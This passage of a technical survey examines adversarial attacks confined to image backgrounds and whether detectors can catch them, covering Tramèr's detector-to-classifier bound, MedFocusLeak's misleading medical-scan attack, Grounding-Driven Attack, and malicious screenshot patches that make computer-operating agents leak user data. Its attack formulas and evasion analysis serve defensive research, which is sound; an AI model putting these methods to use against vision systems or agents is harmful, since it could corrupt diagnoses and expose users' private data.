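For example, one detector from 2021 wrongly flagged 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4. Its classifier mislabeled 5% of clean images. These error rates add up to 44%, so the system would be robust on at least 56% of images. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

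Tramèr made this comparison for 14 detectors, including five described earlier:

| Detector | Dataset and claimed budget | Implied classifier accuracy at half the budget | Comparison classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
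| Noise test | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the detectors were weaker than they seemed. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, but he read their results as estimates of worst-case performance, which is a stricter reading than some developers, including Ma and colleagues, intended.

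The noise test is one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it completely at the same budget. This kind of comparison can therefore cast doubt on a detector's claim but not confirm it.

Results for certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, fit the theorem closely. Allowing rejection roughly doubled the perturbation size these methods could handle, as the theorem predicts, with little other benefit. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

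### The comparison with newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since then. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the best CIFAR-10 entry from 2021 has 66.56% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the current leader, from 2024, has 73.71%. The baseline also seems fairly reliable. A stronger attack reduced one leading entry from 75.28% to 73.10%, whereas re-tests reduced several detectors to zero.

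A classifier's accuracy cannot rise as the attack budget grows, so these figures also limit its accuracy at other budgets. The Mahalanobis claim implies an accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255, above the top leaderboard model's 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Another detector's claim implies 96% at 2/255, higher than any leaderboard model's accuracy even without an attack.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. One claim that Tramèr found suspicious implied 68% accuracy at 1/255, which would no longer require a breakthrough. Another implied 76% at 5/255, which would still require one.

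The same calculation applies to GeoDetect, whose k-NN score caught 95% of attacks on CLIP at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 1.6% on ImageNet. Suppose it did as well against every possible attack, and the encoder's accuracy on clean images was 76.2%, as Radford and colleagues reported for their best version. The implied classifier would have an accuracy of at least 100 − 5 − 1.6 − 23.8 = 69.6% at 4/255. That is almost as high as the billion-parameter model's accuracy, and far above the 46.69% average for the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench*.

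A nearest-neighbor score is very unlikely to achieve this on an encoder that was not trained to resist attacks. In GeoDetect's own adaptive tests, k-NN's performance dropped sharply, which suggests that it can't. GeoDetect's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because the theorem concerns average distances, not the worst case.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out a good, fast detector, because the robust classifier built from it may be impossibly slow. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because robust classifiers don't seem to be limited by computing power. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can produce a classifier that resists attacks on every training image but not on new ones, which suggests that it needs more data. The classifier built from the detector uses no data beyond what the detector was trained on. It does extra computation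 only when it classifies an image, and researchers know of no way to gain much robustness by doing that.

The worst case also includes perturbations that exist but that no attacker could find in a reasonable time. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) points to earlier work that used digital signatures to build classifiers that attackers with realistic computing power can't fool, although an attacker with unlimited power could. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to defenses that rely on limits on attackers' computing power.

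Limits on computation can also hurt the defender. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task in which each input contains a label in plain text and an encrypted copy of the same label. A classifier can read the plain one. An attacker submits inputs in which the plain label is random and the encrypted one is correct. Without breaking the encryption, no detector can tell these inputs from ordinary ones, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. They also proved that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders with far less computing power than the attacker, or a defense that withstands all attackers with far less than the defender. The proof doesn't show which is true of recognizing photographs.

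The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that examine many images together, as USAD does. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied systems that adapt to a batch of unlabeled test images and can reject some of them. They proved that, under certain conditions, the ability to reject images lets an adapting system tolerate perturbations three times as large. The proof doesn't guarantee that their method will find a suitable model. A simpler version of the method reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cited. The top model on RobustBench has since reached almost the same figure without adapting to test images or rejecting any.

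The definition of robust risk with detection also puts no penalty on rejecting an altered image, even one that differs from the original by a single brightness level. An operator would hardly want to reject such images, since ordinary compression changes images by more. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore penalizes each rejection, and the penalty can be higher for smaller perturbations.

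Most importantly for an operator, the theorem doesn't rule out detectors that catch weaker attackers. A detector could catch every image that PGD produces, or every transferred attack, and still miss other perturbations within the same budget, so its success would imply nothing about robust classifiers.

### Applying the argument to an encoder

The same proof works for a bare encoder, with embeddings in place of labels. Suppose a detector accepts x, and every image it accepts within ε of x has an embedding within some small distance τ of the clean embedding φ(x). Given an image x̂ within ε/2 of x, one can search for an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂ and output its embedding. By the triangle inequality, the accepted image is within ε of x, so its embedding is within τ of φ(x).

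A detector that caught every harmful perturbation of CLIP at 8/255 could be turned into an encoder, though perhaps a very slow one, whose embeddings barely changed at 4/255. This is an inference from Tramèr's proof, not a published theorem. Nobody seems close to building such an encoder. Even with the encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues retrained, LLaVA lost more than half of its performance at 2/255.

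### When only the background may change

The argument also works for background-confined attacks if the mask is fixed and known. For example, a shop might always photograph its products in the same central square, so that everything outside it is background. We can define the distance between two images as the largest change to any background value if they agree on every object pixel, and as infinite otherwise. If x̂ agrees with x on the object, and x′ agrees with x̂, then x′ agrees with x, and the background changes add up as before. The triangle inequality therefore holds, so a detector robust to background changes of ε yields a classifier robust to background changes of ε/2.

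The mask usually comes from running a segmentation model on the image, and the attacker may be able to influence the result. For example, in an image of four pixels, pixels 1 and 2 might show the object. The attacker changes pixel 3, and the segmentation model then labels pixel 3 as object and pixel 2 as background. A search restricted to the new background can't change pixel 3 back, so it can't reach the clean image. The search can change pixel 2, which produces images that the detector's guarantee doesn't cover and that the detector may accept with a wrong label.

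The proof therefore needs a further assumption, and it is enough to assume that no permitted change to the background alters the mask. Suppose instead that the classifier searches for images from which the attacker could have produced x̂ using half the budget. The clean image is always one of them, and it is then enough to make the weaker assumption that the others differ from the clean image only in the clean image's background, and by no more than the full budget. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) provides notation for sets of images that could be perturbed into the same image, but doesn't prove this result.

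These extensions to masks are also inferences from Tramèr's proof. The closest published conditions are in Palumbo and colleagues' theorem about batches, which applies when an attacker can reverse any permitted change and can split it into three equal stages. A fixed mask meets both conditions, but if the mask shifts under attack, the changes may not be reversible. Tramèr notes a similar obstacle for patch attacks. If one small patch turns x into x̂ and a second patch elsewhere in the image turns x̂ into x′, a single patch of twice the size may not be able to turn x into x′.

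Even with a fixed mask, it is hard to say which detection claims are suspiciously strong. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards that Bunzel used let the attacker change any pixel. Classifiers should do better when only the background can change, so their accuracy on those leaderboards is only a lower bound on their accuracy against background attacks.

For some images, the classification problem may even be easy. If the mask is reliable, the system can paint the background gray before running the encoder, and then no change to the background affects the output, though the encoder may lose some accuracy without the background. This system meets the definition of robustness with detection without ever rejecting an image, so it wouldn't alert an operator to an attack. If the mask comes from a segmentation model, an attacker who can shift the mask could leave some altered pixels unpainted or have part of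 the object painted over.

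## Experiments with attacks that change only the background

Experiments since 2019 show that changing only the background can make a model wrong, even though the main object's pixels seem to matter most. Most of these experiments didn't attack a modern vision encoder, and few measured how much restricting changes to the background weakens the attack.

### The masked perturbation

The attacker multiplies the perturbation δ by a mask M before adding it to the image:

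x′ = x + M ⊙ δ, where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

M is 1 for background pixels and 0 for object pixels, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The only change to PGD is to reset the object's pixels to their original values after each step. The attack still computes the gradient from the whole image, so it can tailor the background to the object.

The mask lowers the largest possible ℓ2 size of the perturbation. If all n values in an image may change by up to ε, the limit is ε√n, and if only a share s of them may change, it is ε√(sn). For a 224 by 224 pixel color image and ε = 8/255, confining the change to 60% of the image lowers the limit by only 23%, from about 12.2 to 9.4.

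The loss of effect can be larger, because in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain small perturbations, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of values changed, not to its square root. If all the weights are about equally large, changing 60% of the image by 8/255 has about the same effect as changing all of it by 4.8/255.

| Share of the image that may change by 8/255 | Largest ℓ2 size | Whole-image budget with the same effect on an even weighted sum |
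|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.2 | 8/255 |
| 60% | 9.4 | 4.8/255 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 2/255 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.8/255 |

Schlarmann and colleagues ruined LLaVA's answers with a whole-image budget of 2/255. If an attack's effect is proportional to the perturbed area times the budget, perturbing a quarter of the image at 8/255 could be enough. But a model probably gives the object more weight than the background. If the object fills 40% of the image and its weights are three times as large, the background contributes only a third of the possible shift. The budget needed for a background-only attack therefore depends on how much the model uses the background.

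### How the background affects the embedding

The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP cuts an image into 196 square patches and represents each one as a vector. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding after the last layer. In simplified form, each layer updates it as follows:

new CLS = old CLS + Σⱼ aⱼ · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from patch j (or from the CLS token itself), and the attention weights aⱼ add up to 1. An attacker who changes the background can alter vⱼ for the background patches and also raise those patches' attention weights, which leaves less weight for the object. If the background's total weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the object's share falls from at most 0.8 to at most 0.4, even though none of its pixels have changed.

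The patches also attend to one another, so a change in the background can alter the vectors of the object's patches. The object's outline rarely follows the patch grid, so some patches contain both object and background pixels. In many older convolutional networks, the background affects the label more directly because the network averages the features from all positions before choosing a label. A background that fills 60% of the image supplies about 60% of the terms in that average.

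Background attacks matter mainly because models don't learn to ignore backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested how much CLIP relies on them. They grouped an image's patches into clusters with similar vectors, stopped the CLS token from attending to one cluster at a time, and measured how far the image's similarity to a caption fell. A large drop means CLIP relied on that cluster. In one example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, mainly from the water around it.

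Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scenery, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points. It fell by more than 50 points for three classes and hardly at all for three others. Some of this drop could come from flaws in the edited images, and they warn that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove reliance on the background.

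On ordinary photographs, only 9.1% of CLIP's ImageNet errors were attributed to the background. Nearly half came from confusing similar classes, such as two species of ape. The background may still be a good place for an attack, because ordinary backgrounds usually suit the object and seldom point strongly to a wrong class, while an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage.

### Early tests on image classifiers

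In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first attack to make limited changes to background pixels only. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, by using a small network to draw a box around the main object and then running PGD on the pixels outside it. The classifier's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was never among its top ten predictions.

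| Object | Share of pixels changed | Confidence before | Confidence after | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 15.5% | 0.93 | 0.0004 | Hand blower |
| Triceratops | 35.6% | 0.98 | 0.0004 | Coral reef |
| Great white shark | 48.0% | 0.53 | 0.0000001 | Parachute |
| Snail | 70.7% | 0.88 | 0.000002 | Bakery |

The hammer example shows that an attack can work by changing only a small part of the image. But the test used only nine images, one of which the classifier had mislabeled before the attack. Rothberg and colleagues don't give the perturbation budget for this test, and they acknowledge that the boxes were imperfect, so some of the altered pixels belonged to the objects.

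They also attacked small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving the middle of each image unchanged. This time they stated the budget, 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77/255, which is far too large to go unnoticed. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 0.1% on MNIST, but only from 95.2% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10.

The classifiers' losses give a rough measure of how much the mask weakens the attack. On MNIST, the loss was 61.8 under the background attack and 68.2 under an attack on the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 3.0 and 54.0. The mask therefore weakened the attack only slightly on digits, where the attacker could alter the empty border, but greatly on photographs of objects. Neither network resembles CLIP, so the size of the effect may be different for CLIP.

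On CIFAR-10, training only on background attacks also left the loss on clean images at 0.21, whereas ordinary adversarial training, which uses attacks on the whole image, nearly doubled it to 0.40. Training on background attacks reduced the loss under a background attack from 3.0 to 0.2, but it gave little protection against an attack on the whole image, where the loss was still 45.4.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, relaxed the restriction and gave the foreground and background separate budgets. In one illustration, the object's pixels could change by 4/255 and the background's by 20/255. Their reasoning was that people mostly look at the object, so a stronger change elsewhere may not arouse suspicion even if it is visible. The attack maximizes

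L(x + δ) + λ · S(x + δ)

where L is the classifier's loss and S is the share of a viewer's gaze that should fall on the foreground, according to a model of where people look. A larger λ makes the attack avoid patterns that draw the eye to the background.

For some datasets, the same gaze model was also used to generate the mask. A pixel counted as foreground if its predicted share of attention was above the midpoint between the image's lowest and highest values. The resulting foreground may leave out part of the object or include something else that attracts attention.

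Tong and colleagues report that the attack defeated classifiers trained to resist ordinary perturbations. Training on the attack produced classifiers that resisted it better. But because the attack could also change the foreground slightly, the results don't show how well an attack confined to the background would work. They suggest that an attacker limited to the background could compensate by making larger changes there, where people pay less attention.

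### Replaced scenery, visible patterns and screens

The term "background attack" also covers large, visible changes. *ObjectCompose* (2024) keeps the object and replaces the background using an image generator. The new background either follows a different text prompt or is optimized to mislead the model. A person would see a normal-looking picture of the same object somewhere else, so the attack goes unnoticed only if nobody has the original for comparison. Agarwal and colleagues' edited photographs are similar, but nobody optimized them to cause errors.

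*Attack Anything* (2024) targets object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene. It leaves the objects untouched and optimizes a pattern for the area around them, in both digital images and physical scenes. The attack's success shows that the surroundings can disrupt a model even when the object is fully visible. However, a pattern that has to survive being photographed will generally be easy to see, so this result doesn't establish whether a change of 8/255 would work.

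Attackers can also put instructions for an AI agent in a background. *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (2025) reports attacks on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The altered patch can be part of a desktop background or a picture on social media. When it appears in a screenshot, it can make the agent take a harmful action, such as sending out the user's private data. The same patches worked with different user requests and screen layouts.

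The wallpaper is irrelevant to the task the user gave the agent, but the encoder processes it along with the rest of the screen. The attacker doesn't need to cover the whole screen or alter the program the agent is using. However, a screenshot has no single main object, so the result is weak evidence about photographs in which one object dominates.

### MedFocusLeak

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues ran the most extensive test of subtle background changes in *When Background Matters*, which they presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, is designed to make chat models give a plausible but wrong reading of a medical scan.

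The attack has four main parts:

- **A false finding.** GPT-4 changes a few words of the correct findings, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The attack writes this text on a blank image and optimizes the result to serve as its target.
- **A mask.** MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis. The attack may change only the ten largest square patches that fit in the rest of the image.
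- **Surrogates.** The perturbation makes random crops of the scan resemble the target according to four versions of CLIP, much as M-Attack does.
- **An attention term.** This rewards the attack for drawing a surrogate's attention toward the altered patches.

The attention term is

log(A_fg) − log(A_bg)

where A_fg and A_bg are the total attention on the foreground and on the altered background, and the attack tries to make the result as small as possible. If the foreground receives four times as much attention, the term is 1.39, and if they receive the same amount, it is 0. The formula uses a single mask for both quantities, so "foreground" seems to include any background that the attack leaves unchanged. The attention map comes from a layer that fuses image and text. CLIP has no such layer, and the paper doesn't name the model that supplied it.

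The tests used 1,000 scans and a perturbation budget of 16/255. GPT-4 compared each model's answers for the original and attacked scans and scored the attack from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score and its range across six kinds of image: X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammograms and close-up photographs of skin. For the last three models, the average is the mean of those six results.

| Model | Type | MedFocusLeak | Range by kind of image | Best earlier attack |
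|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | Open, general | 0.79 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open, general | 0.75 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.68 | 0.29–0.93 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | Commercial | 0.48 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial | 0.48 | 0.43–0.52 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.40 | 0.35–0.44 | 0.35 |

In one example, a model reported a possible brain tumor in the original scan but described the attacked scan as normal. In another, a model described a skin lesion as possibly harmless before the attack and as suspected melanoma afterward.

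MedFocusLeak scored higher than five earlier attacks, including M-Attack, even though those attacks were not designed to avoid the main subject. This doesn't show that the background is a better target, because the earlier attacks came from work on everyday images, while MedFocusLeak was built for medical findings and has an extra attention term. Ghosh and colleagues didn't run MedFocusLeak without the mask, or with the mask reversed so that the attack could change only the diagnostic region.

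"Background" also means something different in a medical scan. The area outside a tumor may be empty or may contain other tissue from the same patient. A doctor could use some of that tissue in the diagnosis, whereas a beach behind a dog has no bearing on whether the animal is a dog. Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker on images with little background, such as tissue slides.

### What the judge measured

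A score of 0.48 is an average rating, not the share of scans on which the attack succeeded. Under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 mean a partial or ambiguous result, and scores above 0.7 are only for answers that change a diagnostic detail while still describing the same kind of scan.

The instructions also assign 0.2 to 0.3 to an answer that doesn't meaningfully change the diagnosis, so a harmless rewording should not score zero. Yet some variants of the attack averaged as low as 0.03, a score meant for answers that describe the wrong kind of scan or add unrelated findings. The judge may not have used the scale consistently.

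The judge compared the model's two answers with each other, not with the correct diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues kept the settings the same for both answers, but a chat model can change its wording or even its conclusion after a harmless change to an image. The paper reports no control that added random noise of the same strength to the same patches, which would have shown how much of the score came from the attack.

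In a second test, on 100 chest X-rays, the attack counted as successful whenever the diagnosis was wrong. It succeeded on more than 90% of the X-rays with BioMedLlama-Vision. This measure is easier to interpret, but the paper doesn't report how often the model was wrong on the unaltered X-rays.

It is also not entirely clear whether the attacker changed the prompt. The description of the threat allows changes to "the image and/or prompt", and the conclusion mentions changes to both image and text inputs, but the evaluation used the same prompt for the original and attacked scans. Most likely, the attacker used the false text only to build the target, and the victim model received an altered image with an ordinary question. If the prompt did change, the scores overstate the effect of changing the background alone.

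Ghosh and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their description of the changes as imperceptible. They obtained an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with a medical version of CLIP, but this measures the effect on an encoder, not what a person can see. Three medical interns rated the image quality at 3.5 on average, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes in an image that is still readable and 5 means no visible difference. The interns rated M-Attack's images at 3.1.

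The paper tested two defenses, adding random noise to the image and ComDefend, which compresses and reconstructs it. With these defenses, the score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. Both defenses try to remove the perturbation rather than flag the image, and the paper reports no test of a detector.

### Which parts of MedFocusLeak mattered

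Ghosh and colleagues removed or weakened several parts of the attack and recorded the judge's score. The full attack's score on Gemini varies slightly between their tests.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.39 |
| Without the attention term | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Image part of the target only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
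| Text part of the target only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Budget of 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Budget of 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Without the largest CLIP surrogate | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The attention term made a clear difference on all three models, which is consistent with the idea that altering the background works better when it also reduces attention to the object. But the paper doesn't report attention maps from the attacked chat models, so it is unclear whether their attention shifted as the surrogate's did.

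The choice of surrogates mattered even more. Without the largest of the four, the attack almost stopped working on Gemini and MedVLM-R1. Removing any of the others weakened the attack less, although the score on Gemini still fell to between 0.15 and 0.31. The background attack therefore depends on surrogates that resemble the victim model, as other transfer attacks do.

Many tests of detectors used a perturbation budget of 8/255 or less. At 8/255, the score on Gemini in these experiments was only 0.34, not far above the score for a failed attack on the judge's scale. A strong transfer attack through the background may therefore need a perturbation about twice as large as the ones in those tests.

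The attack also worked best with ten patches. Adding more made the scan look less like the original without raising the overall score, which combines success with similarity. Scores are hard to compare across the paper because the main tables multiply success by similarity, while the test of individual surrogates takes the square root of that product.

### Evidence that the main object is a better target

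Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, argue instead that attacks on one encoder often fail on other models because they waste much of their perturbation budget on the background.

Part of their evidence compares which image patches matter most to different models. For each of several models, they found the top 20% of patches, then measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. LLaVA's patches had an overlap of only 11% with those of a large version of CLIP, about the same as two random sets would have. The overlap was 22% when they instead selected the patches most relevant to a caption of the image. Hiding those patches also changed the model's captions much more than hiding random ones.

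Their method, Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), therefore gives more of the budget to regions that match a caption. Each pixel's limit is

ε(i, j) = r · ε + (1 − r) · ε · R² · M(i, j) / ΣM

where M(i, j) measures how relevant the pixel is to the caption, ΣM is the total over all pixels, R² is the number of pixels, and r is 0.2. These regions usually include the main object, but they can include scenery too. If the caption describes a dog on a beach, the beach also counts.

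The table compares GDA with VT-Attack, which disturbs an encoder's patch vectors without using a caption and was the strongest earlier method in these tests. Each figure is the share of image descriptions that an AI judge rated as successfully disrupted. Using several surrogates and random image transformations strengthened the attacks on the three commercial models.

| Victim | VT-Attack | GDA |
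|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 81.7% |

GDA did better on every model, but it may have used larger perturbations. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 8/255, which in their formula is an average over the image, not a maximum. If the relevant region covers a quarter of the image evenly, pixels there can change by 27.2/255 and the rest by 1.6/255, which allows an ℓ2 size 1.7 times as large as a uniform limit of 8/255 does. Some of GDA's advantage could therefore come from larger perturbations instead of from where it places them. GDA also uses a different loss, which pushes the image away from its caption and disrupts the patches that match each noun.

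These results don't directly contradict MedFocusLeak. GDA only has to make a description wrong, which it can naturally do by weakening the evidence for the main object. MedFocusLeak is meant to add a particular false finding, which the surrounding area may have room for. The recent attack in *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) fits this pattern. It makes a chat model miss an object by changing the encoder's representation of the object's own region until it resembles the background.

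The two attacks also differ in their images, surrogates, budgets and judges. Neither paper compares altering the object with altering the background using the same attack and the same number of altered pixels. Together, the papers suggest that an attack is usually more effective if it alters the object as well as the background, but that changing only the background can still do serious harm with a large enough budget.

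## Whether detectors can catch attacks confined to the background

Searches of research preprints found no study that tested any of the detectors described so far on attacks confined to an image's background, though the searches weren't exhaustive and one may exist. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) come closest to addressing the problem in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*. They built a detector for driving cameras that uses the whole image, and wrote that it might perform worse when a perturbation covers only part of the image, but they didn't test this. For now, any answer has to be inferred from tests on other kinds of attack.

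### Noise measured over the whole image

Some detectors look for the fine noise that a perturbation adds to an image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) adapted a filter from steganalysis and reliably detected PGD on MNIST at several attack settings. If such a detector combines local measurements into one number, that number usually changes less when the attacker alters a smaller area.

Suppose the noise in a clean photograph has a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels everywhere. A perturbation with a strength of 8 levels, unrelated to this noise, raises the total standard deviation to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5 wherever the attacker adds it. The table shows the result when a detector measures the noise in many equal-sized patches and takes either the average or the median.

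| Share of the image altered | Average noise | Median noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

If the attacker alters fewer than half of the patches, the median can't exceed the noise in the noisiest untouched patch, however strong the perturbation is. Many backgrounds fill more than half of the picture, but an attacker who knows the detector uses a median can leave part of the background unaltered. The average always rises, but an increase from 3.0 to 4.4 may be no larger than the difference between a daylight photograph and an indoor one.

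These figures assume that the attacker keeps the same budget, which may not be enough. In the weighted-sum model with even weights, changing a quarter of the image by 8/255 has the same effect as changing all of it by 2/255, but the root-mean-square change over the whole image is twice as large, at 4/255. An attacker who has to compensate for the smaller area could therefore be easier to detect by noise. MedFocusLeak, the background attack on medical scans, needed a fairly large budget of 16/255 for its best results.

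The kind of background probably matters too. Carlini and Wagner found that one early detector worked on MNIST only because attacks brightened the black border around the digits. A plain studio backdrop or the empty margin of a scan should make added noise similarly easy to find, while gravel or leaves could hide it.

### Scoring patches separately

A detector can avoid this dilution by scoring small patches and flagging the image if any patch looks unusual. But every patch is another chance for a false alarm. If each of the 196 patches that CLIP's ViT-B/16 version reads has an independent probability α of exceeding the threshold in a clean image, the false-positive rate for the whole image is

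1 − (1 − α)¹⁹⁶

If a detector flags an image when any of its 196 patches exceeds a threshold, and patches exceed it independently, then a 5% false-positive rate per image requires a per-patch rate α of 1 − 0.95^(1/196), or about 0.026%. This means only about one clean patch in 3,800 can exceed the threshold.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold rises from 1.6 standard deviations above the average, for a single score, to 3.5. If a perturbation raises a patch's score by two standard deviations, that score has a 64% chance of exceeding the lower threshold but only a 7% chance of exceeding the higher one. But the attack usually alters many patches. With 10 altered patches, the chance that at least one exceeds the higher threshold is about 52%, and with 50 it is about 97%. Patch scores therefore work well against changes that are strong in a few places or moderate in many, but can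 miss a faint change to a small area.

Patches in a real image aren't independent, because a grainy photograph tends to be grainy everywhere. Setting the per-patch false-positive rate α to 5% divided by 196, or 0.0255%, keeps the image's false-positive rate at or below 5% however the patches are related, but it may be stricter than necessary. A simpler method is to record the highest patch score in each of many clean images and choose the threshold that 5% of those scores exceed.

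An attack confined to the background also leaves the object's pixels unchanged, so a detector could use them as a reference. Camera noise affects both regions, so subtracting one region's noise level from the other's would cancel much of the difference between grainy and smooth photographs. Any remaining difference could indicate an altered background. This idea is untested, and backgrounds are often out of focus, so the two regions can differ in fine detail even in photographs that haven't been attacked.

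### Scores based on an embedding

Detectors such as k-NN compute their score from the embedding alone, so a background attack and a whole-image attack that produce the same embedding get the same score. Confining an attack to the background changes the score only if it limits how far, or in which directions, the attacker can move the embedding.

The distance it moves puts a limit on the k-NN score. When an embedding moves by some distance, its distance from any clean image changes by at most that much, and so does the average distance to its nearest neighbors:

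kNN(x′) ≤ kNN(x) + ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

If clean images score 0.50 on average and the threshold is 0.60, a detector can't flag an average image whose embedding has moved by less than 0.10. GeoDetect's near-perfect results came from attacks that could change every pixel by up to 8/255 to push the embedding away from its clean value. A background attack that moves the embedding just far enough to change a label could raise the score much less. Still, any successful attack on the encoder has to move its embedding, so these scores should respond better than whole-image noise measurements when the altered area is small.

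This argument doesn't apply to a detector that uses a different encoder from the attacked model, as A4D does when it uses CLIP to protect another classifier. In the earlier example of 55% agreement between two models, the attack has a tenth as much effect on the second model as on the first. If the attacker also alters only a quarter of the image, the effect on the second model falls to 2.5% of the effect that altering the whole image would have on the first. A4D might still respond to grain in the background, but nobody appears to have tested how well its captions about damage match an image that is only partly damaged.

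Detectors that alter an image and compare the model's answers should also avoid dilution, because they measure how much the answer changes rather than how many pixels the attack changed. There is some indirect support for this in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, where adding noise to scans or compressing them lowered MedFocusLeak's scores, so these changes must have undone part of the attack's effect. A detector could look for the resulting change in the model's answer, though its false-positive rate would depend on how often the same noise or compression changes the answer for a clean scan.

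Background attacks may need to change pixels by larger amounts, which could make them harder to undo. Rounding colors to 5 bits, for example, erases many changes of 2 brightness levels but can't erase a change of 16.

### Searching for the region responsible

Detectors of patch attacks assume that the attacker altered only part of the image. SentiNet finds the region that most influences a classifier's output, then tests whether that region also misleads the classifier when placed in other images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, reproduced SentiNet and found that its success depends on how many images the patch works on. It caught 99.8% of the largest patches when they were designed to work on 16 images, but 57% when they were designed for one. It caught only 0.7% of adversarial eyeglasses, which mislead a face recognition system about one person.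 A PGD perturbation made for one photograph's background would probably have little effect in other photographs, so SentiNet would be a poor choice for detecting it.

TaintRadar, the detector that Li, Liu and colleagues developed, doesn't need the patch to work on other images. It examines an image in four steps:

1. It uses gradients to find the region that supports the predicted label, and covers that region.
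2. It notes which K other labels gain most from the covering, and finds the region of the original image that suppresses each one.
3. It takes the part that all K regions have in common.
4. It covers only this common part and flags the image if the original label drops too far in the classifier's ranking.

A patch has to suppress many labels from one small place, so the K regions overlap heavily. In a clean photograph, the evidence against different labels comes from different places, so the overlap is small and covering it changes little.

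The tests of TaintRadar used a VGG16 classifier and visible patches on ImageNet photographs. With a false-positive rate of about 6%, TaintRadar caught 80% to 100% of the successful patches in the bottom right corner, depending on their size and design. It usually did slightly worse when the patches were in random positions, where they could cover the main object. It also caught 91.5% of images with a patch in each of two corners. Placing a patch in the background is therefore not enough alone to evade TaintRadar.

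TaintRadar is designed for a small, contiguous region, so it may work less well against a faint change across the whole background. If support for the wrong label comes from all around the object, the K regions may overlap little, and covering the overlap may leave most of the attack in place. If they overlap a lot, the detector has to cover most of the background, which can also change the label's rank in a clean photograph.

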